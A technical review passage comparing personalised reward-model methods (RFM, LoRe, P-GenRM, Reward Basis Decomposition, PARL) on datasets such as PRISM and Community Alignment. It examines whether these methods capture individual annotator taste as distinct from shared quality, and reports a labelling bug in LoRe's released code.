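Barreto and colleagues tested RFM on simulated users to control how much the users disagreed. They computed 13 features of the answers in UltraFeedback, such as length, number of adverbs and how many words were synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated user either likes or dislikes each feature, so there are 2¹³ (8,192) possible users. A user always prefers the answer with the higher total across these features. They did not give RFM the 13 features, so it had to learn its own from the users' choices.

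The researchers then measured accuracy on 500 users who had not contributed to training. RFM adapted well to a new user from 30 ranked examples, and with only 10 it predicted about 70% of the user's choices. Its advantage over a pooled model grew with the number of training annotators and the variety of their tastes, as the theory predicts.

When the researchers refitted only the pooled model's final layer to a new user's 10 examples, the model did no better than before. Features learned without annotator IDs had apparently lost the differences these users disagreed about, so a developer can't count on being able to personalise a finished reward model.

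The simulated users are easier to learn from than people. Their choices follow a weighted sum of features, the form RFM assumes. They also never choose carelessly, so 10 of their labels carry more information than 10 of a person's, and a score of 100% is possible.

They also have no equivalent of general quality. The researchers deliberately chose features that are neither good nor bad, so when likes and dislikes are equally common, the users' tastes cancel exactly and no answer is better than another for the population as a whole. Real people who disagree about length still agree that the facts should be right. The experiment shows that RFM can learn opposed tastes, but not whether it separates them from quality.

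Another test used existing reward models in place of users, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for the PersonalLLM dataset. These reward models were trained on human choices, so they reflect the averaged views of real groups. The researchers kept only pairs on which at least three reward models differed from the majority. Given 50 examples from a reward model left out of training, RFM matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. The filter removes many pairs with an obvious winner, but some of the remaining disagreements may reflect errors in the reward models rather than preferences.

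### Smaller gains with real annotators

Lee and colleagues compared several methods on new simulated and real users. The simulated users come from PersonalLLM, in its most diverse setting. The real users come from TL;DR, which contains people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and PRISM, in which participants from 75 countries rated answers in their own conversations with chatbots. The table gives the share of choices each method predicted correctly.

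| Method | PersonalLLM (simulated) | TL;DR (real) | PRISM (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.9% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

On PersonalLLM, the pooled model beat all the personalised ones except VRF. On the two real datasets, VRF's lead over the pooled model was only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Poddar and colleagues had reported gains of 10% to 25% for VPL, but on data with clearly conflicting tastes. Bose and colleagues had reported 71.0% for LoRe on new PRISM users, against 61.0% for their pooled model, though with a different base model.

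The 90.5% in the table shows how much even "very diverse" simulated users have in common. PersonalLLM uses ten reward models to score eight answers to each prompt. In Bose and colleagues' version, each simulated user is a mixture of those ten models, with weights that sum to one, and each pair consists of the user's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. Reward models trained on human choices will often agree about such extremes. The mixture also has the same mathematical form as LoRe, so strong results there come partly from matching the simulator.

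Chen and colleagues attribute the small gains on real data to rigid annotation instructions, which remove many of the differences between annotators. If everyone has to put accuracy first and ignore tone, their labels will contain little personal taste for a model to learn. Small gains therefore don't prove that people have similar tastes.

### Written personas

An annotator can also be described in text instead of numbers, so that a person can read and correct the description. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a persona for each user from a handful of their choices. The model first generates possible reasons for the user's preferences, predicts the user's choices from them, and discards the reasons that lead to wrong predictions.

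This step resembles the label-consistency filter, but the method repeats it on ten random selections of the user's choices. It then keeps the set of guessed reasons that best predicts other choices by the same user, which the reasons weren't written to explain. The model condenses these reasons into a persona, and a similar search selects past choices to show alongside it.

To test this, Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. They kept users with at least five preference pairs, prompts that GPT-4o mini rated as suitable for personalisation, and pairs on which five model judges disagreed. The last step should remove many pairs with an obvious winner, although judges also disagree about facts. These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B:

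| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no user information | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| Judge with persona and examples | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| Pooled reward model | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Reward model with persona and examples | 69.7% | 62.7% |

The persona and examples clearly helped the judge on Chatbot Arena. But a pooled reward model, which has no information about the user, beat every personalised method that did not build on it. Adding personas and examples to that reward model made it slightly better on one dataset and slightly worse on the other, both within the margin of error. The pooled model was trained on many more labels, so the table doesn't show that personalisation is useless. Still, a model can predict about two thirds of these choices from what users have in common, even after a filter meant to select personal ones.

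Ryan and colleagues also checked the personas against what PRISM users had said they wanted from a chatbot. With the largest Llama model, GPT-4o mini judged 56.1% of personas to be a strong match for their own user and 46% to 47% to be a strong match for a user picked at random. The personas contain some information about the individual, but much of their content would suit another user almost as well.

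The personas' contents help explain this. When the researchers grouped the Chatbot Arena personas by theme, 73 fell under "Accuracy and Precision" and only 8 under "Humor and Playfulness". A persona that describes its user as valuing accuracy is probably correct, but it would be correct for nearly anyone.

### A new rubric for each situation

A fixed persona fits poorly when a user wants brief answers while driving and expressive ones at leisure. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a new persona and a weighted rubric for each question. The model reads the question and three of the user's past choices, describes what the user is likely to want in this situation, and scores the answers against the resulting criteria.

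Training has three stages. In the first, OpenAI's o3 model writes example analyses with access to the user's past choices and stated preferences. The researchers filter these examples and fine-tune a Llama model to produce similar ones.

In the second stage, the model no longer sees the stated preferences and has to infer them. It learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

0.5 × coverage + 1.0 × correct choice

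A judge scores coverage from 0 to 1, based on how well the analysis reflects the user's stated preferences, or model-written ones if the user gave none. The second term is 1 if the answer the user chose gets the higher score, and 0 otherwise. The third stage gradually adds harder pairs and rewards only the correct choice.

P-GenRM can also draw on other users when scoring. It groups users into 50 clusters by the embeddings of their written analyses, and each cluster has a typical profile called a prototype. For each question, the model writes several rubrics for the user and one for each of the most similar people in the same cluster. It averages the scores from the user's rubrics, separately averages those from the similar people's rubrics, and adds the two averages.

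| Llama 3.1 8B | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| After stage 1 | 66.8% | 57.1% |
| After stage 2 | 71.1% | 63.8% |
| After stage 3 | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| With 16 own rubrics and 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |

P-GenRM outperforms the pooled model only after reinforcement learning. Before any averaging, it finally leads by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.0 on PRISM. Most of the further improvement comes from averaging, since 32 rubrics written only for the user reach 75.6% accuracy on Chatbot Arena and 67.7% on PRISM. Adding rubrics from similar users mainly achieves the same accuracy with less computation, and using 16 of these rubrics instead of 8 lowers accuracy.

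The researchers also tried scoring with only the rubrics of similar users. Eight such rubrics reached 66.9% accuracy on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, compared with 73.6% and 65.8% for eight of the user's own. Other people's rubrics retained about 70% of the accuracy above chance on Chatbot Arena and about half on PRISM. Because the method picks people who are similar to the user, this retained accuracy may reflect shared tastes as well as general quality. The remaining gap is evidence that the user's own history matters.

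Accuracy also rose with the number of past choices, from 59.8% with one to 72.7% with three, and then levelled off. But the version with one choice did worse than a pooled model that had none, which makes the rise harder to interpret. A version of P-GenRM trained without any history would be a better baseline.

A test on LaMP-QA provides less evidence about individual users. Reward models ranked six chatbots by their answers, and Zhang and colleagues compared these rankings with those of three stronger models that saw the users' criteria. P-GenRM's average rank correlation was 0.638, against 0.619 for a much larger Qwen model. With only six chatbots, that difference equals the smallest possible change in the correlation for one of the three subject areas. The rankings also add up scores across users, so a reward model could produce them through good general judgment alone.

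### Quality and taste in the same weights

One P-GenRM user shows what a "personal" rubric can contain. The user, whom Zhang and colleagues say they did not select for effect, asked for music recommendations and later asked whether people are responsible for their immoral actions.

| Criterion | Weight, music | Weight, morality |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 30 | 30 |
| Factual accuracy | 20 | 25 |
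| Fluency and clarity | 15 | 20 |
| Creativity and depth | 10 | – |
| Range of ideas | 10 | – |
| Philosophical engagement | – | 15 |
| Values and openness | 10 | 5 |
| Safety and tone | 5 | 5 |

The three largest weights in each rubric, which total 65 of the 100 points in one and 75 in the other, go to qualities that almost everyone wants. The rubric may describe this user accurately, but a weight of 30 on helpfulness doesn't show whether the user cares about it more or less than other people do. Training doesn't require the rubric to show this, since the coverage score rewards any stated preference, however common.

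A vector of weights has the same problem, but there it is possible to subtract an average. Let w̄ be the average weights across people and d_u the user's difference from them. Then

r_u = w̄ · φ + d_u · φ

Suppose all three people in the earlier example give accuracy a weight of 2, while persons 1 and 3 give detail +1 and person 2 gives it −1. The average is 2 for accuracy and ⅓ for detail. Person 2 differs from the average by 0 on accuracy and −4/3 on detail. Accuracy has the largest weight in person 2's vector, but that weight doesn't reflect a personal preference because all three people share it.

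Prediction accuracy measures only how well a method estimates the sum of the two terms. A method that estimates the shared term better, for instance because it trains on more data or makes the judge reason more carefully, will therefore be more accurate even if its personal term is worthless.

Subtracting the average can also make carelessness look like taste. In the Bradley-Terry model, larger weights mean more consistent choices. A person with average tastes who chooses half as consistently would get weights of 1 and ⅙. Subtracting the average would give −1 for accuracy, as if this person cared less about facts than others do, when they were only less careful in choosing. Poddar and colleagues describe a related problem in reinforcement learning for many users at once, which they studied with simulated robots. The scale of the learned rewards can vary greatly between users, so the researchers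 rescaled them.

The individual features also have no fixed meaning, although Barreto and colleagues suggest reading each one as a criterion that people use. In a model with unrestricted weights, we can replace two features with their sum and their difference, adjust everybody's weights to match, and get exactly the same rewards. A feature might stand for brevity, or for a blend of brevity and accuracy, and we can't tell which from people's choices. The user's total difference from the average, d_u · φ, stays the same under any such change, so it is safer to examine than the individual weights. It reflects the user's taste if it predicts their choices better than another user's difference would.

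## Testing whether the personal part is real

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, fitted a reward model that separates what annotators share from how each one differs. They could then delete the personal terms, or score one person's choices with another person's weights, and see how many choices the model still predicted. On two large datasets of real choices, they found no reliable benefit from the personal terms. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, did find a small benefit from personal weights on one of the same datasets.

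### Two datasets that record who chose

These tests need many choices from each person, with an annotator ID on every label. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to chat with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, but were instructed to focus two thirds of their conversations on personal values or controversial subjects. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The top-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers per turn. The researchers did not define a good answer, so PRISM lacks the rigid instructions that PAL's developers blame for the small gains on other real data.

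In a survey before the conversations, participants largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter, rating them 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed far more about the importance of value alignment, which averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26. Their survey answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices, even though the ratings seem to separate general quality from personal preference.

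PRISM has two weaknesses as a test of personal taste. The median participant made only 19 comparisons, and the answers may be too similar to reveal what people disagree about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested the problem of similar answers by relabelling PRISM's answers with a judge that always favoured one kind of value, such as traditional over secular. Standard training methods mostly failed to teach a chatbot the judge's preference, because the answers rarely differed in that way. The researchers then had one model write four answers together and told it to represent diverse values. Chatbots fine-tuned on these answers beat their original versions about 70% to 90% of the time, compared with roughly half for chatbots trained on PRISM's answers.

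Zhang and colleagues used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each comparison offers four answers, and the median annotator made 67 comparisons. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can also directly compare how annotators differ on identical material.

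They also surveyed 15,000 other people in the same countries, who chose among answers written to express opposing values. People's average leanings varied widely within every country. But each person saw only about seven prompts for each pair of opposing values, so some of that variation would have appeared even if everyone had chosen at random.

### Separating the two terms

Eldagla and colleagues' method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), gives person u the reward

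r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u)

Here e(x, y) is a list of 4,096 numbers that Skywork, a frozen open reward model, computes for the prompt and answer. The matrix V condenses them into K features, with K between 1 and 20. The weights w̄ are the same for everyone, and δ_u is how person u's weights differ from them.

A developer could fit each person's weights first and subtract the average afterwards. RBD instead fits both terms at once, by minimising

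average of −log σ(r_u(chosen) − r_u(rejected)) + λ_pop ‖Vw̄‖² + λ_δ · average of ‖Vδ_u‖²

The first average runs over all pairs and the last over all people. The two penalties limit the size of the shared and personal terms separately. After tuning on validation pairs, the researchers set λ_pop to 0.01 and λ_δ to 10. At these settings, the penalty for a taste that everybody has is a thousand times smaller in the shared term than it would be if the taste were repeated in every personal term, so the fit puts it in the shared term. A personal term grows only if this improves the predictions for that person by more than it adds to the penalty.

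The weights can be negative, so a single feature for detail can serve both person 1 and person 2, whereas LoRe needs two. As in other models with unrestricted weights, the individual features have no fixed meaning. But the choices constrain the shared direction, Vw̄, and each person's own direction, V(w̄ + δ_u), so Eldagla and colleagues report only those.

Even for the shared direction, the predictions are more stable than the direction itself. The researchers split 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves and fitted a shared direction to each. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Yet their scores on held-out pairs correlated at 0.92, and one half's direction predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own did. It is therefore safest to compare two directions by their predictions.

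### Using another person's weights

The simplest test is to set every δ_u to zero after fitting and measure the remaining accuracy. A second test, the other-user comparison, is to score a person's choices with a direction fitted to someone else. The weights from the earlier three-person example can serve as an illustration. Person 2 chose B over A, A over C and B over C.

| Weights used | Accuracy | Detail | Person 2's choices predicted |
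|---|---|---|---|
| Person 2's own | 2 | −1 | 3 of 3 |
| Person 1's | 2 | +1 | 2 of 3 |
| Population average | 2 | +⅓ | 2 of 3 |

Person 1's weights predict both of person 2's choices against C, because C contains the error. Person 2's taste is needed only to predict the choice of B over A. Comparing a "personal" model with another user's weights therefore excludes the accuracy that comes from identifying a better answer.

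Scoring with the population's direction gives a useful third result. If a person's own direction does better than another person's but not better than the population's, it probably captures some of that person's real taste, but the estimate is too noisy to be useful. If all three do equally well, the model captures nothing personal that helps.

A gap between scores obtained with a user's own history and with another user's can still mislead. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) points out that the two histories differ in subject matter as well as in preferences. Accuracy for someone who mostly asks about cooking may therefore drop when a programmer's history is used, even if the two have identical tastes. The difference in subject matter can create a gap where no personal taste exists but is less likely to hide a real one, so it threatens positive results more than null results.

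Hong and colleagues ran a similar control on answers written with and without a user profile. A judge with no profile preferred the answers written without one in 62.5% of comparisons. That share fell to 54.8% when the judge saw the user's true profile. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of this drop, so more than half of the effect depended on the profile matching the user, and the rest appeared even with the wrong details.

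### What happened with real annotators

For Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues used 200 people with at least 50 English-language pairs each and a median of 225. Choosing one answer out of four can produce three pairs, so 225 pairs may represent only about 75 separate decisions. They held out whole conversation turns for testing, so that no turn had answers in both the training and test sets.

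Skywork alone predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices, and RBD added 3.0 percentage points. Setting every personal term to zero lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across runs, so all of the improvement came from the shared direction. In the other-user comparison, people's own directions did about as well as other people's on both Community Alignment and PRISM.

To check whether the penalty had shrunk the personal terms too far to help, the researchers tried nine values of λ_δ from 0 to 16. The personal terms didn't help at any of them. They also didn't help for the 37 people with at least 250 pairs each.

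In a third test, the researchers fitted V and w̄ to data from 140 people, held both fixed, and learned only δ_u for each of 60 new people.

| Pairs from the new person | Shared direction only | With personal term |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Skywork scored 63.8% on the same people. The shared direction scored nearly three points higher, even for people whose data wasn't used to fit it, and adding a personal term never improved its score. With only five or ten pairs, the personal term seems to have fitted mostly noise.

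"Shared" here means shared by these annotators when judging these answers, which isn't the same as general quality. On one test split of Community Alignment, the direction fitted to that dataset scored 70.5% and Skywork 63.6%, but the direction fitted to PRISM scored only 59.8%. A taste common to one group, or a habit encouraged by one set of prompts, can end up in the shared term. (Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters often share a preference for unsafe answers over refusals.)

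The contents of the shared direction are also hard to name. Eldagla and colleagues compared it with directions for concepts such as confidence and fluency, building each direction from contrasting examples written by a language model. When two models each wrote examples for "repetition", the resulting directions were partly opposite, even though both sets of examples looked correct.

### Planted tastes

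A method that can't detect personal taste would also produce these results. Eldagla and colleagues checked for this possibility with positive controls, planting known tastes in the data and testing whether RBD could recover them.

The first control had 60 simulated users, each of whom liked some of ten concepts and disliked others. For each of 60 prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 20 answers, one strong and one weak on each concept. Every user judged answers from the same pool, because if each user had received answers written for them, a single direction shared by all users could have scored well just by detecting whom an answer was written for.

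| Direction used | Accuracy on held-out prompts |
|---|---|
| Skywork alone | 48.0% |
| One direction for everyone | 52.2% |
| Another user's | about 58% |
| The user's own | 91.1% |
| The true planted direction | 100% |

These figures come from one split of the data. Across four runs, a user's own direction beat another user's by 40 points on average. For real annotators, the difference was about zero.

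This control also shows the value of negative weights. With a single feature, RBD reached 89.0% and LoRe 50.9%, which is close to guessing. LoRe needed two features to reach 88.8%. However, RBD predicted well without precisely identifying each person's taste. In a related test, for about half of the users, the fitted direction was closer to another user's planted taste than to their own.

The second control used PRISM's real answers, with about 15 pairs per person. The researchers removed any preference along one direction in the embedding, then added an artificial one in which half of the people liked that direction and half disliked it. Adding this preference raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. People's own directions scored 88%, compared with 57% for a single direction fitted to everyone. So PRISM has enough data per person for RBD to find a strong preference of this kind.

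Neither control tests whether weak tastes can be detected. In the PRISM control, the artificial difference was half as large as the typical real difference between two answers, and making it eight times larger barely changed the accuracy. Even the weakest planted taste was therefore easy to find. In the first control, the simulated users never chose carelessly, and the researchers dropped pairs on which a user was nearly indifferent.

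Both controls also define tastes as directions in the same Skywork embedding that RBD uses. They therefore show that RBD can find tastes of this form, but not that people's tastes take this form.

### A correction to LoRe's results

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe, using about four examples per person, reached 71.0% accuracy on new PRISM users, ten points above their pooled model. While preparing the comparison with LoRe, Eldagla and colleagues found a serious error in its released code. The code stored each chosen answer as ordinary text but each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers reached the model with extra brackets and quotation marks. A model could pick the chosen answer from its punctuation alone.

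With this error, accuracy on held-out pairs was about 98%. After the correction, it fell to about 59%, no better than the base reward model. Eldagla and colleagues also corrected the code's reference reward, which had come from an internal part of the network instead of the part that produces the score.

LoRe's developers indicated in private correspondence that the formatting error had affected their published figures. The exact effect is unclear, since 71% is far from the 98% that the faulty code produced. But the ten-point lead is no longer good evidence for personalisation. The comparison in the VRF paper had already found no lead on PRISM.

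On Community Alignment, the corrected LoRe scored about three points below Skywork. LoRe correctly predicted 99.5% of its training pairs but only 61% of held-out pairs, while RBD predicted 72.5% of training pairs and 67% of held-out pairs. LoRe had largely memorised its training data, whereas RBD's penalties kept RBD from doing so. RBD's six-point lead over LoRe therefore reflects better control of overfitting, not a better model of individual preferences.

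### Personal weights on a named feature

Movva and colleagues first looked for ways that answers differ, then for people who disagree about those differences. They embedded each answer, subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the results. This small network has 32 features and reconstructs each difference from about four of them. GPT-5 described each feature in words after reading five pairs in which that feature was strong. A smaller model then applied each description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept only the descriptions that matched the feature's behaviour.

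The resulting features resemble generated criteria, such as "presents information in narrative prose, not as an itemized list". Annotators had explained some of their choices in Community Alignment, and 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted random inactive features.

To measure how subjective a feature is, they let its weight vary between annotators:

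P(annotator a picks A) = σ(α + β_a z + γℓ)

Here z is how much more of the feature A has than B, and ℓ is the difference in length. The constant α allows for a general leaning towards A or B, and γ is the weight on length. The annotators' weights β_a follow a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ. To estimate τ, the researchers first estimated each annotator's weight and its margin of error, then calculated how much the weights still varied after allowing for those errors. A large τ means that annotators differ in how they weight the feature, which marks it as subjective.

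This separates stable differences from noise without asking anyone to judge the same answers twice. The same contrast, such as prose versus a list, comes up in many pairs, so each new pair partly repeats earlier ones.

| Feature | Average weight β | Spread τ | Share with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Draft text without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | about 13% |
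| Concrete, practical suggestions | +0.39 | 0.22 | about 4% |
| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | about 10% |
| Outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 | about 39% |

The 18% is Movva and colleagues' estimate, and the other shares follow from the bell curve. The choice between prose and lists is by far the most subjective feature. Most annotators prefer lists, but a sizeable minority prefers prose. Nearly everyone likes practical suggestions (third row) and people differ mainly in how much, so a high τ doesn't have to mean that people want opposite things. For outdoor activities, many people fall on either side of zero, but hardly anyone has a strong preference.

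Some of the spread in annotators' weights may come from carelessness. Carelessness shrinks all of an annotator's weights, which produces more spread for features that matter more on average. The published results fit this pattern, since the five most subjective features all have large average weights and the five least subjective have small ones. But carelessness can't change a weight's sign, so it doesn't easily explain annotators who prefer prose.

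Movva and colleagues fitted a general model to annotators with fewer than 100 labels each. For each remaining annotator, they adjusted only the weight on prose, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. They then measured performance on held-out choices by AUC, the chance that the model gives A a higher probability in a pair where the annotator chose A than in one where they chose B. Guessing scores 0.5. Adjusting this one weight improved AUC by up to 1.1%, a statistically significant gain. When they used only a few conversations, picking those whose answers differed most clearly in format helped.

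### Why the two results differ

The most likely explanation is the choice of feature. Movva and colleagues estimated one extra number per person, for a contrast they already knew divided people. In most runs, RBD estimated between 5 and 20 numbers per person, for features it had learned mainly from what people have in common. With so few choices from each person, the extra numbers can easily add more noise than information.

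RBD also has a version with one number per person. Its only feature is the shared direction, so a personal weight can strengthen, weaken or reverse all of a person's preferences together, but it can't represent someone who agrees with the majority about everything except lists. On Community Alignment, the weight reversed the direction in only 13 of 1,000 fits. In the other 987 fits, removing the personal term couldn't change any prediction.

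RBD's results varied by only about 0.2 points between runs, so a full-point gain in accuracy from the personal part would probably have been visible. But Movva and colleagues measured AUC, which can rise when a model becomes more confident about the right pairs without changing any of its choices. Their 1.1% gain in AUC may therefore correspond to a smaller gain in accuracy.

Their gain may also not be entirely personal. The general model learned from people who gave few labels, while the test used people who gave many. If frequent annotators as a group disliked lists less, adjusting each person's weight would partly correct for that difference. Preferences about prose did vary with age, education and gender. Giving each annotator the weight fitted to another frequent annotator would help separate group differences from individual ones, but the published comparison is only with the general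 model.

The two teams also used different embeddings. RBD depends on a model trained to give every answer a single score, and this training may discard the features people disagree about. In the experiments with simulated users, refitting the last layer of a pooled reward model to a new person didn't help either. Movva and colleagues used a general-purpose text embedding, which wasn't trained to score answers. Testing RBD with that embedding would show whether the choice of embedding matters.

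Differences in the people or the amount of data explain less. Both teams used only English-language material from Community Alignment and focused on people with many labels, and RBD found no gain even among the people with the most labels. PRISM has much less data per person, so its null result is weaker evidence about slight personal preferences.

### What a null result can establish

RBD's result gives developers with similar data a good reason to use the shared direction alone, since it predicts choices as well as the personalised version and needs no information about the user. The result also shows that a dataset can have annotator IDs and plenty of disagreement without supporting a personalised reward model.

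Despite this result, people may have stable tastes. RBD can miss a taste that is weak, applies only to certain prompts, or isn't represented as a direction in the embedding. A dataset can also fail to reveal a taste that rarely affects which of the available answers is best. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) formalizes this condition for models with shared features and personal weights, proving that they can learn quickly from people's choices only if users differ along all the directions of reward that could change the best answer.

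It is also unclear how much personal taste remains to be found. RBD gets about a third of the held-out choices wrong. Some of these errors must be noise, some may be differences in quality that the model missed, and some may be taste. We could estimate the noise by asking the same people to judge the same answers again. This seems feasible, since *PRISM-X* (2026) has already re-recruited PRISM participants for an experiment on personalised training.

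A more direct experiment would add the prose-versus-list contrast to RBD as a fixed feature and fit one weight for it per person. If people's own weights then perform better than other people's, the original null result came from a poor choice of features. If they don't, Movva and colleagues' gain probably came from group differences or from how they measured it.

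## Checking criteria against one person's history

Written criteria can be checked against a person's history, unlike the fitted features in the last two sections, which mostly have no names. For example, a reader can check whether "uses short sentences" describes someone's last ten reviews. The history-consistency test keeps a criterion only if it holds across many items from one person's past. Like asking people to rate the same painting twice, the test is meant to distinguish habits from passing quirks by looking for repetition.

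Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, built this test into PARL, a method that derives personal criteria from texts a person has written. They applied PARL to Amazon reviews by 2,242 users, posts by 2,452 Reddit users and headlines by 827 news writers.

### Keeping what recurs

PARL's generator reads up to ten of a user's latest texts and proposes ten criteria about how the person writes, whatever the topic. A judge then applies each criterion to each of those texts. PARL keeps the criterion if

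(texts that satisfy it) / (texts checked) ≥ τ

Qiu and colleagues suggest a threshold τ as high as 1.0, at which a single failure removes the criterion. Suppose a reviewer writes informally in all ten reviews and jokes about the price in one. The test keeps "is informal" and removes "jokes about the price". But if all ten reviews are grammatical, it also keeps "is grammatical". The test therefore removes the noise described earlier but does not separate the shared part of a rating from the personal part.

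A strict threshold also rejects real habits. A habit that appears in 90% of someone's texts has only a 35% chance of appearing in all ten. Even a habit present in every text fails if the judge misses it in one. A judge that is right 97% of the time would pass such a habit only 74% of the time, assuming independent errors. Criteria that are easy to confirm are more likely to survive, and many of those will be true of nearly everyone.

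The instructions call for traits that distinguish the user from other users, but the generator receives only one person's texts, so it has to guess which traits are unusual. One sample criterion in the Reddit instructions is a conversational tone with frequent use of "I" and "my", which describes many Reddit posts.

### Rewarding criteria that machine text fails

PARL's second step uses reinforcement learning to push out criteria that any competent text would meet. For each user, Qiu and colleagues take one more text that the generator hasn't read, and have five systems based on a small language model write their own versions of it. One system has no information about the user, while the other four see some of the user's past texts, and three of those have had extra training. S(text) is the judge's average probability of answering "yes" across the user's criteria. The margin reward is

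Γ = Π σ(κ · (S(user's text) − S(machine text)))

The product runs over the five machine texts, σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model, and κ is set to 20 so that small differences in score have a clear effect on Γ. If the user's text scores the same as all five, Γ is 0.5⁵, or 0.03. A lead of 0.1 over each raises it to 0.53, and a lead of 0.2 raises it to 0.91. If the user's text leads four of them by 0.2 but ties with the fifth, Γ falls to 0.47, so the highest-scoring machine text affects Γ most.

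This discourages general criteria because they dilute the average lead. Suppose a rubric has one criterion, on which the user's text leads by 0.4. Adding "is grammatical", which every text meets, halves the average lead to 0.2, and adding two more criteria like it cuts the lead to 0.1. Γ drops from almost 1 to 0.91 and then to 0.53.

Qiu and colleagues compare three versions of the reward. PARL-0 rewards only a high S(user's text). PARL-B uses only the margin, so it can favour a criterion that the user's text barely meets if the machine texts score lower. PARL-A multiplies the margin by S(user's text), which favours criteria that the user's text clearly meets and the machine texts don't. PARL-A and PARL-B both halve the reward if only one criterion passes the consistency test.

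### Results with and without the margin

The table gives the share of new texts that satisfy every criterion in the user's rubric. The "strongest imitator" is whichever of seven systems did best.

| | User's own text | Model with no user information | Strongest imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, PARL-0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon, PARL-A | 93.1% | 27.2% | 90.5% |
| Amazon, PARL-B | 93.0% | 56.7% | 92.7% |
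| Reddit, PARL-0 | 95.4% | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| Reddit, PARL-A | 84.8% | 21.9% | 77.0% |
| Reddit, PARL-B | 86.0% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
| Headlines, PARL-0 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Headlines, PARL-A | 83.2% | 33.1% | 81.4% |
| Headlines, PARL-B | 80.4% | 41.4% | 75.0% |

The first row shows most clearly that consistency isn't enough. PARL-0 produced ten criteria per Amazon user, all of which passed the consistency test, but every impersonal machine review met all ten, so the criteria weren't specific to the individual. With the margin, PARL-A kept about four criteria per user, and only 27.2% of the impersonal reviews met them all.

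The all-or-nothing scoring makes this gap look larger than it is for a single criterion. When PARL-A's Amazon criteria were scored one at a time, the user's own review met them 97.7% of the time, and the impersonal review, written without any information about the user, met them 56.5% of the time.

The lead over the strongest imitator is much smaller, at 2.6 percentage points on Amazon, or roughly 60 of the 2,242 users. That imitator was one of the five systems PARL trained against, and it had been fine-tuned on people's reviews and then rewarded for overlapping with the words the user actually wrote. Qiu and colleagues tested seven more systems that were not in the training or the table, and none beat the strongest imitator under PARL-A. The criteria therefore don't seem to depend on traits specific to the five training systems. But all the imitators used the same small model, Qwen3-8B,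 and a stronger one might close the 2.6-point gap.

The ablations show what each step contributes to that lead.

| PARL-A on Amazon | User's texts that pass | Lead over strongest imitator | Users with at least one criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, up to 10 past texts | 93.1% | +2.6 | 99.3% |
| No consistency test | 91.6% | +1.1 | 90.5% |
| No reinforcement learning | 93.1% | +0.1 | 49.1% |
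| 8 past texts | 92.1% | +1.9 | 99.1% |
| 5 past texts | 91.8% | +0.2 | 96.7% |
| 2 past texts | 93.0% | −0.7 | 91.3% |
| No past texts | 95.3% | −1.8 | 81.1% |

Removing the consistency test more than halves the lead, and removing the training nearly eliminates it. In the last row, a generator that had read nothing by the user wrote criteria that the user's text met 95.3% of the time, more often than when it had ten texts to read. A high pass rate on someone's own writing is therefore not evidence that a rubric is personal.

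Qiu and colleagues conclude that PARL doesn't need an extensive history. That seems optimistic, since five texts gave a lead of only 0.2 points and many users of a new service will have fewer. Rewarding longer rubrics didn't help. The average rose from 4.0 to 6.6 criteria per user, but the strongest imitator then passed slightly more often than the user did.

### Machine text as a stand-in for other people

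The margin compares a person with machines, so it can remove only traits the machines share. For example, a generator might write four criteria for our informal reviewer.

| Criterion | User's texts | Machine texts | Other people's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes about the price | rarely | rarely | rarely |
| Is grammatical | always | always | nearly always |
| Is informal, with loose sentences | always | rarely | usually |
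| Ends with advice for parents | always | rarely | rarely |

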